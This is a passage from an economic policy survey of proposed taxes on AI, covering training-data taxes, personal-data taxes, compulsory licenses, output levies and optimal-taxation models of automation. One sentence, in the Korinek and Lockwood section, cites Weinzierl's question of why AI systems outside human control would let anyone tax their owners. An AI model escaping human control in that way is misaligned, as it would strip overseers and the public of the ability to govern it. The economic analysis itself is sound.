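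The 45-terabyte figure is wrong, though, because it counts the raw web text OpenAI collected before discarding most of it. Faivre and Cen put GPT-3's training data at about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly 1 terabyte. To tax GPT-3 $1 billion for that much data, the rate would have to be 47 times as high. The tax on the skin cancer detector would still be only $34, but the tax on the frontier model would be $357 billion. A leading developer might be willing to pay $7.6 billion in tax on a model, but a tax of $357 billion would amount to a ban.

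The formula spares small models trained from scratch, but many narrow tools are now made by further training a general model. A hospital that trained an open model with 100 billion parameters on one additional gigabyte of medical notes would owe about $12,700 at the original rate. The exemption would not help, because the model's first developer has already used it up.

The draft also considers a tax that rises more steeply with size, which would hardly affect mid-sized models but would make the largest unaffordable. This is risky because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. Suppose the government sets a tax of $1 trillion on models of the size it fears, and someone then gets the same abilities from a model half as large. The tax on the smaller model would still be a prohibitive $500 billion under the simple formula, but could be as low as $1 million under a steep one.

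The revenue would go to social programs such as retraining or a basic income, to AI safety research, or to poorer countries. None of it would go to individual creators, although the draft describes artists' anger about unpaid use of their work as a way to win support for the tax.

Readers of the draft objected that AI risk differs from pollution. A thousand drivers cause about a thousand times the harm of one, but most of the danger from a new level of AI may come from the first company to reach it. Once a model is public, they argued, a high tax on training weaker ones does little for safety. One commenter suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the current leader's size, such as 30 percent. The same commenter doubted that a tax was the right tool, since perhaps five companies have a realistic chance of building AGI, and an international body could require each of them to get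 permission instead. Another warned that developers would rent servers in a country without the tax, or train parts of a model separately and combine them. The drafters doubted that separately trained parts could match a single large model. They had also noticed that companies that had already trained large models would owe nothing for them, which would give those companies an advantage over newcomers.

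### Repetition, synthetic data and practice

If training uses each token once, this data tax is almost the same as a compute tax. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token and four bytes per token, parameters times bytes is about two thirds of the training FLOP. Training the frontier model above would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that computing would cost around $125 million, and the $7.6 billion tax would be about 60 times as much.

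The two taxes can produce different bills when a developer trains on the same data repeatedly. Developers can usually train a language model on a text about four times before repetition becomes much less useful than new text. A developer could therefore train on 15 terabytes four times instead of 60 terabytes once. This would take the same amount of computing and probably produce a slightly worse model, but the data tax would drop from $7.6 billion to $1.9 billion if repeats didn't count. The draft is unclear on whether they do. Its formula uses the size of the dataset, but its enforcement plan relies on chip logs of how much data went through the system, which would include every pass.

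Synthetic data, which is generated by other models, is a harder problem. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax to help creators could count only training samples that are not synthetic. Exempting synthetic data makes some sense for that purpose, but it would make the tax useless for slowing AI, because developers could have an existing model rewrite training text and train on the untaxed version. The exemption could even hurt creators by giving developers a reason to license less human work. Taxing synthetic text like any other would only partly close this loophole, because a developer could still have a model condense 60 terabytes of rambling web pages into 10 terabytes of clear lessons and pay a sixth of the tax.

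Models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task such as fixing a program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. If a developer gives its trillion-parameter model 100,000 problems of 2,000 bytes each, the problems total 200 megabytes, and the tax on them would be about $25,000. But if the model makes 1,000 attempts at each problem, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it produces 4 terabytes of text. If those attempts count as training data, the tax would be about $508 million.

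A government could fix all these problems by counting every token each time a model trains on it, whether the token came from a person, another model, or the model being trained. But that count, multiplied by the model's number of parameters, is a measure of training compute, so a data tax meant to slow AI is either easy to avoid or an indirect tax on compute.

### State taxes on personal data

Most bills that US state legislators call data taxes would charge companies for collecting information about consumers and have little to do with training. A pending New York bill would put a monthly tax on businesses that collect data on more than a million residents, at a rate that rises with the number of people, according to BillTrack50's *NY S04489* (2025). According to an article in Tax Notes, an earlier version of the bill treats personal data as a commodity like oil or precious metals. Appleby's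 *Data Extraction Taxes* (2026) develops the comparison into a framework for states, based on the severance taxes that companies pay to extract minerals.

OpenAI and Google would probably owe the New York tax, because more than a million New Yorkers use their products. But they would owe the same amount whether they trained on one message or ten thousand from each person, and they would owe nothing for training on novels or computer code. Anyone who collects text from the open web would also struggle to comply. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, a company would have to determine which people in its records live in New York.

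Other places have already passed such charges. Chicago enacted a social media data tax in 2025 that closely follows the New York bill, according to *Checking In on Data Taxes and Related Reforms* (Enrich, Mazerov and colleagues, 2026). Illinois then adopted a fee on social media platforms of 10 to 50 cents per user per month (MultiState, 2026). New Jersey now charges data collectors and brokers between $5,000 and $1.5 million a year, depending on how many customers' data they collect, and Kentucky has extended its sales tax to data brokering. New Jersey's maximum charge would be negligible for a frontier developer, and the state exempts data that a company has stripped of identifying details.

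Courts may strike down state data taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law from 1998, bars states and local governments from taxing online commerce more heavily than ordinary commerce. The trade group NetChoice has sued Chicago partly on that ground, and the case was undecided in July 2026. Enrich and colleagues think states should win the close cases, and find it odd that Congress still protects the internet as if it were an infant industry. The act would not block a federal data tax.

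Omri Marian, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, would go much further and make data a main source of government revenue. An income tax requires the government to know where income arises, who owns it and what it is worth. Marian argues in *Taxing Data* (2022) that none of these is clear when a company combines pieces of information from millions of people in many countries and each piece is worth almost nothing alone. Gigabytes are easy to count, and internet providers already do so. Marian would tax heavy users on each gigabyte they send or receive, with a generous exemption for everyone else. For example, New York could charge Google $1 for each gigabyte that passes between Google's servers and addresses in the state. Arthur Cordell proposed a similar "bit tax" in the 1990s, and almost every government that considered it rejected it.

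At $1 per gigabyte, the tax would raise very little from AI training. A 60-terabyte training set would cost $60,000, even if all of it came from New York, while an hour of high-definition video, at about 3 gigabytes, would cost $3. Raising $1 billion from the training set would take a rate of about $16,700 per gigabyte, which would add about $50,000 to the price of streaming that hour of video. Text takes up little space for what a model can learn from it, so any tax on raw volume falls mainly on video.

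Marian says that the tax is efficient because companies will collect nearly as much data as before, but he also says that it can correct the harm that data collection does to privacy and democracy. If companies hardly cut back, most of that harm remains. Brauner (2023), in *Taxation of Information and the Data Revolution*, agrees that income taxes handle information badly, but prefers formulary taxation, which divides a multinational's profits among countries by a fixed formula.

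Other plans would return the money to the public as a "data dividend". Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes suggested a 5 percent tax on the gross revenue of large companies that make much of their profit from Americans' data. He estimated that it would raise over $100 billion a year, which the government could pay out in full. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose their equity tax for a similar reason, but it would collect shares instead of money. Under either plan, a novelist whose books were used to train a model would get the same as everyone else.

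### Taxes, compulsory licenses and damages

Creators want more than the share they would get as citizens, and there are several legal ways to pay them. Faivre and Cen quote the OECD's definition of taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to a government, where "unrequited" means that the taxpayer gets nothing specific in return. Under a compulsory license, an AI company pays a set fee to use copyrighted works, and the owners can't refuse. If a company has used works illegally, a court can order it to pay damages.

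| | Who sets the amount | What the company gets | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Legislature | Nothing specific | Government, which may or may not spend it on creators |
| Compulsory license fee | Law or an official body | Permission to use the works | Copyright owners, usually through a collecting organization |
| Damages | Court | An end to the claim, but no permission for future use | Copyright owners who sued |

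Damages depend on a court finding that the company broke the law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books, the court held that training on the books was fair use, so Anthropic owed nothing for the training. It later settled claims about pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A developer that bought its copies would have avoided that payment too. A tax doesn't require deciding whether training is fair use, so Faivre and Cen see it as a temporary measure while courts and legislatures debate the question. They would give exemptions to companies that pay creators or publish their data sources. They warn that a credit based on the total sum paid encourages a few large deals with publishers, while one based on the number of creators paid encourages many tiny payments.

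### India's mandatory license

India's government has the most developed plan for a compulsory license, which its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set out in the working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) in December 2025. Under the plan, AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not opt out, according to Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025). A new central body, CRCAT, would collect royalties and distribute them to owners who had registered their works. According to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee behind the plan had rejected both free use, which technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators wanted.

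Once a developer started selling a model, it would owe royalties set at a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue. The royalties would also be retrospective, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, so developers of existing models could not avoid them, though they could avoid the hackathon tax.

Nasscom, an industry group whose members include Google and Microsoft, called the royalty a "tax or levy on innovation" in its formal dissent, The Northlines reported. The royalty isn't a tax by the OECD's definition, because the developer gets permission to use the works in return and the money goes to copyright owners. But it resembles a tax in that neither side can refuse the deal and the amount depends on the developer's sales, regardless of how many works it used or how useful they were.

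The payments might be small. A 1 percent charge on a developer with $10 billion in revenue would raise $100 million for CRCAT. Divided equally among a million registered creators, that would be $100 each, before administrative costs. Charges on global revenue would also add up if other countries copied the plan. Ten countries charging 1 percent each would take 10 percent of the developer's global revenue, including revenue from countries with no such charge.

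### European levies on AI output

In the European Union, copyright owners can already forbid commercial AI training on their works with a machine-readable opt-out. Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this is a mistake because checking opt-outs and negotiating licenses is expensive. He expects developers to deal mainly with a few large publishers and record companies, so models will have less information about small languages and traditions. In *Win-Win* (2025), he proposes letting developers train freely on everything and making them pay when they sell the finished system.

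Senftleben's draft rule applies to any system whose output could substitute for a human author's work. A regulator would decide this by asking whether the output would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. The test applies to the system as a whole, not to each text or image. Payments would go to collecting societies, which already collect royalties for musicians and writers. The societies could divide the money by type of work, guided by the genres users mention in their prompts, or spend it on grants and cultural projects. The levy would also raise the price of AI content, and he suggests it could be high enough to offset AI's cost advantage over human authors.

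Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, objects that payments for billions of works would be very hard to administer, that overhead would consume much of the money, and that individual authors would receive little. Senftleben replies that the societies wouldn't try to trace individual works. He relies on a 2013 ruling on Austria's private copying levy, in which the EU's highest court allowed half the money to go to social and cultural institutions, provided they benefited the creators owed compensation and didn't discriminate against foreigners. This answers the administrative objection well, but does less for a writer who wants payment for her own books.

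Samuelson also fears that levies in many countries would together make AI too expensive. Senftleben answers that a company would pay in each country only because it earns money there. His answer holds if each country charges on revenue from its own market, but not if countries follow India and charge on global revenue.

An output levy is much harder to avoid than a tax on training data, because a developer owes the levy even if it reuses the same data or trains on synthetic data. Senftleben argues that charging for models trained on synthetic text is also fair, since they can imitate human writing only because human work was used earlier in the chain. But the link to any particular creator is so weak that the levy is close to an earmarked tax, and he has described an earlier version as a tax on machines. The main legal difference from a tax is that creators have a collective right to the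 money and their societies decide how to spend it. Senftleben prefers this to government grants, because a government might favor some kinds of art. The levy could also cover too much, since the paralegal's contract summary might count as original writing if a person had produced it, although no novelist or journalist lost a sale.

In a November 2025 presentation, Senftleben (2025) added an opt-out. The levy would give creators a kind of basic income, but those who thought they could earn more by licensing their work individually could do that instead. Famous authors would probably opt out because developers would pay more for their work, so the levy would mostly support other creators.

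Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Society also wants AI companies to pay a levy to the press and creative workers. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, he would include people whose work no developer used, because AI competes with them too. For journalism, he would add a separate charge on citizens, like Germany's broadcasting fee, and let voters choose each year which publishers receive the money. Publishers would have to spend a minimum share of their costs on paying journalists, which would discourage them from using the money to automate. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, nobody has yet tried to put the idea into practice.

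The European Parliament took a milder approach in a resolution of March 10, 2026, which called for targeted copyright legislation, according to Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a summary from a collecting society. Parliament favored voluntary collective licenses for each creative sector, with help from the EU's intellectual property office. The resolution is not law, and only the European Commission can propose a bill. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that voluntary licenses leave gaps because some owners never join. It adds that collecting societies have little bargaining power when AI companies can go directly to the biggest publishers, and warns that a compulsory system would take away authors' freedom to refuse.

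### A tax that companies can reduce by licensing data

The "presumptive commons-rent tax", proposed in June 2026, is meant to push companies into paying for data. It starts from the presumption that a highly capable AI system owes much of its value to the commons, meaning Wikipedia, public web pages, open-source code and the records people leave when they use the internet. A company could lower its tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise obtained fairly.

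Suppose an AI system earns $10 billion a year in rents, which are profits beyond what the company needed to make the investment worthwhile. If the law presumes that half of this came from the commons, the company would owe tax on $5 billion. If the company proved that half of the data that mattered came from licensed or other approved sources, it would owe tax on $2.5 billion. The presumed 50 percent share is a placeholder, and the proposal sets no tax rate. At a rate of 20 percent, the company would save $500 million a year by proving where that data came from.

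That saving is also roughly the most that the tax would add to what the company would pay for licenses. If the owners of the data charged more than that, the company would rather pay the government. The tax would therefore give publishers and groups of creators more bargaining power, even if the government collected very little. Money from the tax would go into national funds, or ideally a global one, because people all over the world contributed to the commons.

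Synthetic data would carry the obligations of the models and datasets used to produce it, so a company couldn't avoid those obligations by using one model to generate training data for another. Tax authorities would also check licenses between related companies, since a developer could otherwise set up a subsidiary and buy data from it.

Proving which data mattered is difficult. A company would have to list its sources, document how it acquired them, and run experiments comparing models trained with and without each source. Accredited auditors would judge the results. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat at full scale for thousands of sources, so companies would run them on small models, which may learn different things from the same data than large models do. Large developers could afford the experiments and the licenses, while a small company that had trained on the same web pages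 would pay the full tax.

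## Economic theory on taxing AI as an input to production

Most of the taxes proposed so far would fall on businesses that buy AI, or the computing and data needed to produce it, to make something else. A law firm buys tokens to help it produce legal advice, and a developer buys chip time and training data to produce the tokens it sells. Economists call such purchases inputs, and many think that a government should not tax inputs to raise money. Their main reason is a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

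### Production efficiency

Production is efficient when an economy couldn't make more of one good without making less of another. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should keep production efficient even if it has to use taxes that discourage work or spending. That means taxing what households buy and earn, but not what firms buy from one another.

Suppose a law firm can review a tenant's lease with $8 of AI or $10 of a paralegal's time. If the government puts a $3 tax on the AI, its cost rises to $11, so the firm uses the paralegal. The tenant pays $10, the government collects nothing, and the review uses $2 more in resources than it needs to. If the government instead puts the $3 tax on the finished review, the tax applies either way, so the firm still uses AI. The tenant pays $11, only a dollar more, and the government collects $3, which it could give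 to the paralegal.

The proof assumes competitive markets, prices that reflect every cost, and no untaxed excess profits. It also requires, as Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, that the government have enough separate taxes to influence every relative price, which is the most demanding condition. The government must be able to tax a paralegal and a programmer at different rates even when they earn the same income. It could then help paralegals by cutting the tax on their wages, so it would have no reason to make AI more expensive. Real income taxes don't set different rates by occupation in this way, and several arguments for taxing automation start from that limitation. The theorem still allows a Pigouvian tax on harm to outsiders, including any risk of catastrophe.

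Korinek and Lockwood apply the theorem to compute taxes, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.) Opponents of the tax also make this comparison, including the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection among the things that would cost more. Pascual Restrepo, who has himself made a case for taxing automation, asked the Wall Street Journal why anyone would want to make such things more expensive. US productivity often grew by more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office expects only 1.4 percent a year until 2035, and ITIF counts on AI to help close the gap.

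Muresianu points out in the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that tariffs on capital goods slowed investment and growth in the 1890s.

But the steel argument is much stronger against a high tax than a low one. In the hypothetical market of 100 million tokens at $10 per million, a 10 percent tax raised $91 and cost buyers and sellers $4.50 in lost trades. A 3 percent tax would raise about $29 and cost them about 40 cents. These figures leave out products that companies would have invented if AI had been cheaper. Albrecht thinks such spillovers might even justify a subsidy for compute, but doubts anyone knows how to design one. He also suspects Nvidia already captures much of the benefit of learning to make better chips.

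### How a tax on inputs compounds

A tax on business purchases can also grow along a supply chain. Suppose a cloud provider rents chips to a model developer for $100, the developer sells tokens to an application company for $200, and the application company sells a subscription to a household for $300. Each company adds $100 in wages, other costs and profit. The government could charge a 10 percent excise on every sale, or a 10 percent VAT.

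| Sale | Price with excise | Excise owed | Price with VAT | VAT owed after credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider to developer | $110.00 | $10.00 | $110 | $10 |
| Developer to application company | $231.00 | $21.00 | $220 | $10 |
| Application company to household | $364.10 | $33.10 | $330 | $10 |
| Total tax | | $64.10 | | $30 |

With the excise, the developer pays $110 for computing, adds its own $100, and owes tax on $210, so it pays tax on the cloud provider's tax. With the VAT, the developer charges its customer $20 in tax, subtracts the $10 it has already paid, and sends the government the remaining $10. The household pays exactly 10 percent under the VAT, no matter how many companies were involved in production.

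The excise comes to 21 percent of the original price, and a fourth company in the chain would raise it. One company that did all three jobs, as Google can, would make a single sale and owe $30. The excise would therefore reward mergers and put independent application companies at a disadvantage.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a Cato Institute commentary, Michel (2026) calls the result a hidden and arbitrary tax on final products. Albrecht says a compute tax compounds like a tariff on car parts, where a 10 percent tariff can become a 30 percent tax on the finished car. This overstates the effect of a tax the government charges only once. A 10 percent tax on the chip rental alone would raise $10, and the subscription would go from $300 to $310 unless the companies also took a markup on the tax. The tax in Casar's bill could compound, because two companies in the same chain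 might owe tax on the same tokens.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the technical paper behind their tax advice, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what a government should do if machines become able to perform almost all valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the post-labor stage, people matter less and less as workers but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the AGI stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also consume a growing share of it, for example by building more data centers and power plants.

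Taxes on labor fade during the post-labor stage. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a flat tax on labor income could raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

Maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labor's share, and ε is the elasticity of work with respect to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 1 percent drop in pay reduces work by half a percent. The denominator accounts for the output lost when people work less.

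With ε at 0.5 and capital's share at 40 percent, labor taxes can raise at most 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of output, at a tax rate of 77 percent. If capital's share rises to 90 percent, the maximum falls to 0.1 / 1.05, or 9.5 percent of output, at a tax rate of 95 percent. US taxes of all kinds now come to about 25 percent of GDP. By this formula, labor taxes alone could raise that much until labor's share fell to 29 percent, at which point the rate would have to be 88 percent.

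The formula gives a share of output, not a sum of money. If AI also made the economy five times as large, 9.5 percent of output would be worth slightly more than 46 percent of today's output. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor tax revenue might not fall in absolute terms. They expect governments to look for other sources of revenue anyway, because greater inequality gives them more reason to redistribute.

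It isn't clear that this stage has begun. Korinek and Lockwood point to a decline in labor's share over recent decades. Michel measures the share after subtracting taxes and depreciation (the loss of value as equipment wears out) and finds it close to its long-run average of 69 percent. ITIF agrees that labor's share has fallen, but says that housing and self-employment gained what labor lost, while the share going to machinery and software did not grow. These figures are good evidence against the claim that machines have been taking workers' income for decades, but weak evidence about what far more capable AI will do.

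In the post-labor stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A tax on spending at a constant rate falls on both wages and existing wealth. If the rate is 25 percent, $100 buys only $80 worth of goods, so the tax has the same effect as taking 20 percent of both. It doesn't penalize saving, because someone who waits to spend pays the same rate later and earns the full return in the meantime. Replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

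This is why they would tax AI services sold to consumers but not to firms. A tenant who pastes her lease into a chatbot would pay the tax as a consumer. A law firm that did the same for a client would not, though the client would pay consumption tax on the firm's bill. ITIF warns that a compute tax would send data centers to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. A tax on consumers avoids that problem because it depends on where the customer lives.

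Albrecht rightly says in Economic Forces that a token tax that exempts businesses is in effect a sales tax on AI products. It would not deter an employer from replacing a clerk with AI. Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes only with that exemption, so their support doesn't extend to the plans of Amodei, Weinberg and Casar, which would all tax business use.

Most economists today favor taxing nearly all consumer goods at the same rate, so they would generally not tax a chatbot more than a haircut. Korinek and Lockwood see more reason for different rates once consumption taxes are high, because people would then turn to black markets or do more things for themselves. Digital services are easy to monitor, so the government might tax them more heavily than goods that people can buy secretly.

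They think taxing the chips would discourage investment unless the tax fell only on rents, or excess profits. Michel and Muresianu, who oppose special taxes on AI, also want to tax rents, and think the corporate income tax can do it. Albrecht adds that workers would end up paying a tax on AI capital. Investors would build fewer data centers until their after-tax return matched what they could earn elsewhere, and workers with less equipment would produce and earn less. That argument holds for workers on average, but not necessarily for every group. For example, a tax on AI could lower engineers' wages and raise clerks' wages.

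For the AGI stage, Korinek and Lockwood instead recommend taxing AI capital itself, including compute and robots, because AI systems that reinvest almost everything would generate little human consumption to tax. They compare AI capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it people should harvest each year. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight that people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

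The 4 percent rate applies to the whole capital stock, including the year's growth. If the AI systems' capital grew from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, people would collect $4.8 trillion, almost a quarter of the growth, and leave $115.2 trillion to keep growing. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11 percent if growth is still 20 percent but people are less willing to give up consumption now for much more later.

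Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax their owners. If humans are still in charge, he sees nothing radical about taxing capital, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. He also thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. His objection about control is serious for a runaway AI, but Korinek and Lockwood also describe a less extreme route to the same stage, in which a few people own the AI industry and are too rich to spend much more, and a government could still tax those owners. Weinzierl is more worried about displaced workers, and would rather subsidize work than depend on a basic income.

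### Making up for a blunt income tax

Korinek and Lockwood allow one exception to their advice for the post-labor stage. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that, when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can steer inventors toward tools that make workers more productive. Compute and token taxes might have the same effect, though this stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

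Most economists who would tax automation would do so because the government lacks a better tool, not because they consider automation a vice. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* doesn't address this reason when it compares a tax meant to slow AI with a cigarette tax and objects that "computing is not a vice".

Rebelo and colleagues drop the condition that the government can tax each kind of worker separately. Their model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government knows what people earn, but not what kind of work they do or how many hours they work, so everyone faces the same income tax schedule.

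Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $50. A routine worker makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours. If the government gives generous support to people with that income, a non-routine worker can qualify by cutting back to 800 hours. This limits how generous the government can be. If a robot tax changes the wages to $22 and $48, the routine worker makes $44,000, and the non-routine worker would need about 917 hours to earn the same. Cutting back is then less attractive, so the government can redistribute more. The best tax balances that gain against the loss from using too few robots.

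The tax is temporary because it is meant to help workers who are already in routine jobs and can't switch. Young people can still choose their occupation, and if the government promised to protect routine wages forever, more of them would train for jobs that robots can do. The best tax therefore falls to zero as the older workers retire. Governments may struggle to keep to that plan, since each new one will find another group of workers stuck in routine jobs and want to help them. Gates supported a robot tax for a different reason, to replace lost tax revenue, but in this model automation raises total tax revenue.

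*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) drops the same condition but assumes much less about how robots and workers combine in production. Its analysis mainly requires an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, which it takes from a study of US labor markets from 1990 to 2007. In that study, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent, according to the MIT News article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The paper finds that the best tax is small. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate can fall as robots spread and inequality grows, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

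Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, adds manual workers, who earn less than the routine workers robots replace. A robot tax narrows the gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the gap between routine and manual workers, so the best policy could be a subsidy. He calculates that the best tax for the US would be small, with a benefit equivalent to $21.14 per person per year, or $9.22 if people can change occupations. In the published version (Thuemmel 2023), he favors a subsidy while robots are expensive and a tax once they are cheap. He also finds that a better income tax would achieve most of the gain, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

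The manual workers in his model are a reason for caution in applying these results directly to AI. All three models describe machines that replace routine workers, most of whom have low or middle incomes. The same reasoning would favor a tax on AI if language models mostly replace call center staff, but a subsidy if they mostly replace programmers and lawyers, because a tax would then protect high wages. A single language model can do both kinds of work, and a token tax would not distinguish between them.

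### Whether the tax code favors machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo instead drop the assumption that the government has set its other taxes well. They argue that the US taxes labor too heavily compared with capital, so firms automate too much. According to Michel, who disputes the figures, they estimate effective tax rates of around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software.

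At those rates, suppose an employer pays $40 for an hour of work. The worker keeps $30, which is just enough to make the hour worthwhile to her. A machine that could do the same work costs $38, of which $1.90 is tax. The employer saves $2 by using the machine. But the machine uses about $36 of real resources, while the worker's time is worth only $30, so society loses about $6.

The best remedy is to correct the taxes on labor and capital. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that this would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. If that is impossible, more modest reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and an extra tax on automation would be worthwhile. That tax would do the most good where a machine has only a slight advantage over a worker, as in the example. A compute tax would also fall on uses where AI is far cheaper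 than people or does things they can't, which may be why Restrepo supports an automation tax but not a compute tax.

Michel thinks the tax code is already close to neutral. Employers deduct wages in the year they pay them, and since the 2025 tax law they can do the same for equipment, research and factories, so he sees immediate deduction as equal treatment, not a subsidy. Companies must still spread the cost of other buildings over three to four decades, which Muresianu considers a penalty on investment. At the top rates, federal taxes take about 40 percent of corporate profits, including the tax shareholders pay, and 40.8 percent of wages.

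Employers also owe payroll tax on workers but not on machines. Michel replies that workers bear this tax through lower pay, so hiring them costs no more than it would without the tax. He is right if people would work just as much for less money. If some would stop working, employers have to raise pay to keep them, which gives machines an advantage. Machines also gain an advantage when a minimum wage stops pay from falling. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how strongly employment responds to take-home pay.

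Michel's comparison of top rates is also of little use for judging how taxes affect an investment that only just pays for itself. Suppose a company can buy a $100 machine that will bring in $105 a year later, when the interest rate is 5 percent. Deducting the cost saves $21 in corporate tax, so the company borrows the other $79. A year later, it has $82.95 left after paying tax on the $105, which is exactly what it owes the lender. But it can also deduct the $3.95 of interest, which saves another 83 cents, so a machine that would only have broken even without taxes makes a profit with them. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on investment financed by debt can be negative for this reason.

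Opponents of a compute tax disagree about whether the tax system favors machines over workers. In Economic Forces, Albrecht agrees with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax in total than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would correct that imbalance before creating a new tax, while Michel sees little imbalance. A government could also reduce its subsidies for machines, as South Korea did when it cut tax credits for automation.

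### Slowing automation

Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation, but thinks anyone who cares about output should oppose it. In two recent models, slower automation can be more efficient.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, drop the assumption that displaced workers can quickly find new work, or borrow until they do. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises her income by $11,000 next year. If she could borrow at 5 percent, she would come out ahead. If nobody will lend to her and she is behind on her rent, the $10,000 may matter much more than the $11,000. Firms weigh costs and profits over time at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how much she needs the money now, so they automate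 too fast. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation even if the government didn't care about inequality.

In their simulation of the US economy, the best tax slows the transition so that it takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain as much as if their consumption had risen by 0.80 percent. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, so the overall gain is 0.20 percent. The government could help the displaced workers just as much by supplementing their wages, at about $20,000 for the average worker, but this would cost far more than the US budgets for its similar program for people who lose their jobs to trade.

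*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies how layoffs affect other firms. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on competitors. In an industry of ten firms, a job might cost $50,000 a year with a worker and $15,000 with AI, so automating it saves $35,000. In the paper's illustrative case, a laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of her income and would have spent half of the lost income on the industry's products. The industry loses $17,500 in sales, but the firm that automated the job loses only a tenth of that, $1,750.

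Each job is harder to automate than the one before. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the cost of integrating AI into the next job reaches $33,250, which is its $35,000 saving minus its $1,750 share of the industry's lost sales. To maximize their combined profit, the ten firms would stop at $17,500. They automate nearly twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group, and no firm gains by automating less, even if all of them foresee the result. The best tax per job is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated job and N is the number of firms. Here the tax is $15,750, which is more than the AI itself costs.

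Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a universal basic income would not solve this problem. A firm's customers receive the money whether or not the firm automates one more job, so its decision stays the same. A tax on profits doesn't help either, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after tax.

The size of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax depends on what happens to the missing $17,500. In their basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry, and lower demand reduces prices but not output. They count what firms lose from lower prices but not what customers gain. They report that some excess automation remains when owners spend part of their income in the industry. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear all the lost sales.

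### Rates and end dates

| Model | Assumption it drops | Best tax on automation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Government can tax each kind of worker separately | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in the decades from 2018, 2028 and 2038 | Zero once older routine workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | Government can tax each kind of worker separately | 3.78% to 6.42% in the April 2022 draft; 1% to 3.7% in the later version that Dizikes describes | May fall as robots spread |
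| Thuemmel (2018) | Government can tax each kind of worker separately | 1.8%, or 0.86% if workers can change occupations | Close to zero once robots are cheap |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Other taxes are already right | Above zero only if other taxes stay wrong | Until lawmakers correct the other taxes |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Workers can find new jobs or borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | About zero by year 25 |
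| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs don't reduce other firms' sales | 105% of the cost of AI in the example above | Shrinks as displaced workers recover their income |

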